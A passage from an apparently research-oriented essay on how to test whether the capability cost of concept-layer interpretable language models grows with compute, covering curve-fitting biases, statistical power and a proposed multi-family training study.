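A fitting error could also create a trend that does not exist. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that the parabolas fitted in an IsoFLOP sweep are biased when the tested model sizes are not centered on the best one. A concept layer moves the best size, so testing the same sizes for both families could center one sweep and not the other. If the resulting bias changed with compute, it would look like a growing or shrinking cost.

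The other error makes confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or refitting the law to many random resamples of the data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reproduces an implausibly narrow Chinchilla interval by starting every refit from the finished fit instead of from scratch. It calls this a common shortcut. In a study of trends, the shortcut could make ordinary noise look like a significant change.

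Giving both families the same floor would reduce the uncertainty. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) fixes the floor at 1.55 for every group when it compares models trained with and without faults, and finds that using 1.85 instead mainly rescales one exponent. For concept restrictions, however, a shared floor assumes that the restriction doesn't change the floor, which is part of what the fit should test. If the named concepts permanently leave out information, the restricted family has a higher floor, and a fit with a shared floor would misrepresent this as a smaller exponent or a larger amplitude. Fitting the data with both shared and separate floors would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

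### How many runs a trend takes

For a rough idea of the data required, suppose that each model's loss has a random error of 0.01 nats from sources such as the training seed and imperfect tuning. A real study would have to measure this error. The excess loss at each budget is the difference between two models' losses, so its error would be about 0.014 nats.

The first comparison is between a restriction that adds the same excess loss at every level of compute and one that always has the same effect as halving the compute. In the second case, the excess loss falls by about 0.03 nats for every tenfold increase in compute, starting from a reducible loss of 1.0. The table gives the chance that a study would detect this fall at the usual 5% level by fitting a straight line through the excess losses.

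| Budgets | Range of compute | Runs per model | Standard error of the trend (nats per tenfold) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 times | 1 | 0.019 | 39% |
| 8 | 10 times | 1 | 0.015 | 55% |
| 4 | 10 times | 4 | 0.009 | 92% |
| 4 | 100 times | 1 | 0.009 | 82% |
| 4 | 1,000 times | 1 | 0.006 | 96% |

Widening the range of budgets from tenfold to hundredfold halves the standard error, as much as training every model four times would. Adding budgets within the same range helps less. Guide Labs' autoregressive families share only three budgets, spanning about a tenfold range, so with this much noise their data would resemble the first row.

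A slow growth in the compute-equivalent cost is harder to detect. Suppose the fraction falls from 50% to 45%, 41% and then 36% with each tenfold increase in compute. The loss would differ from that at a constant 50% by no more than 0.02 nats at any budget, because the loss curve flattens as the gap widens. With four budgets spanning a 1,000-fold range, a study would need three or four runs of every model for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

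The table also assumes that researchers know the size of the noise. If they have to estimate it from the scatter of the points around the line, very short series are nearly useless. With three generations and one model of each kind, the slope would have to be nearly 13 times its standard error to count as significant. With five generations, it would have to be about 3 times. Repeated runs avoid this problem by measuring the noise separately. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that the published sets of runs they used have a single run per point, so fits to them cannot account for the noise.

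Differences in compute between runs also affect the comparison. Madsen and colleagues allowed each run to deviate from its target budget by up to 15%. With the example's reducible loss of 1.0 and exponent of 0.15, using 15% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats, twice the assumed noise. Researchers can easily correct for this because they know exactly how much compute each run used.

### A study that could settle it

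A study that could detect a growing cost would use ordinary autoregressive models, because their loss is exact. For diffusion models, the exponent of the fitted loss curve varied from −0.071 to −0.039 in Guide Labs' tests depending only on how the researchers estimated the loss. The study would train six families of models on the same text:

| Family | What the output layer receives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | The full representation |
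| Ordinary with labels | The full representation, but training also rewards the model for predicting the concept labels |
| Full concept layer | Named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual channel |
| No residual channel | Named and unnamed concepts |
| Named concepts, fixed library | Named concepts, with the same library at every size |
| Named concepts, growing library | Named concepts, with a library that doubles for every tenfold increase in compute |

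The family with labels is the control that Koh and colleagues used for birds and X-rays. Without it, a benefit from the labels could hide some of the capability lost to the restriction. The family with no residual channel would extend Madsen and colleagues' experiment to several model sizes to show whether the capability loss grows with size. This family should use a full set of unnamed directions instead of Guide Labs' 256, so that capability lost by saving memory is not attributed to interpretability. Models in the two families with only named concepts would pass on scores rounded to 0 or 1. Parallel runs with raw scores at one or two sizes would show how much leakage matters.

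The compute budgets would be 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations. At each of the three lower budgets, every family would get five model sizes, centered on its best size, and two repeat runs at the best of those sizes. At the highest budget, every family would get three runs at the best size predicted from the lower-budget results. Researchers would also tune the learning rate for each family and size. Guide Labs used one peak learning rate throughout, which may have suited some models better than others.

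The ordinary family needs additional models at 10^18 operations and halfway between the main budgets. The study can then find a restricted model's compute-equivalent fraction by matching it to the ordinary model with the same loss, without estimating an irreducible loss. Since smaller models take little compute, this adds only about 2% to the total. If a restricted model does worse than the smallest ordinary model, the study can report only an upper limit on its fraction.

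The full study would take about 2.3 × 10^23 operations, or three times what Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B. That is roughly 550,000 A100-hours at the speed of Steerling-8B's main training run, which took about 161,000. A version that stopped at 10^21 operations would take about 60% of Steerling-8B's compute. It would cover only a 100-fold range, probably enough to tell a constant excess loss from a constant fraction but not to detect slow growth. Researchers could save more compute by training only the models along the two low-compute edges of the grid of sizes and token counts. In *Skaling*, this took about a tenth of the compute, and the paper's proposed law, fitted to those models, predicted about as well as the standard law fitted to the whole grid.

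Before training the largest models, the researchers would publish predictions for them based on the three lower budgets and commit to a definition of growth. A reasonable definition is that the compute-equivalent fraction falls as compute increases, with a 95% interval for the slope that excludes zero, and that fits with shared and separate floors agree. The researchers would report excess loss in bits per byte alongside this fraction. Each bootstrap refit would start from scratch.

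Researchers would calculate compute both with and without the concept layer's own operations. If the capability cost fell with those operations included but rose without them, the layer's shrinking share of the compute would be hiding the increase.

At every budget, the researchers would also measure the loss on newly learned tokens and continuous scores on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. Annotators would check the same random sample of concept names at each size, since a model could keep the capability gap from growing by using concepts that no longer match their names.

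With little extra compute, the researchers could also train sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models at all four budgets, using the same fixed and growing dictionary rules, and calculate compute-equivalent fractions by substitution. If these fractions rose and fell with those from matched training, developers could use substitution to track the capability cost in later generations without training a restricted counterpart of each new model.
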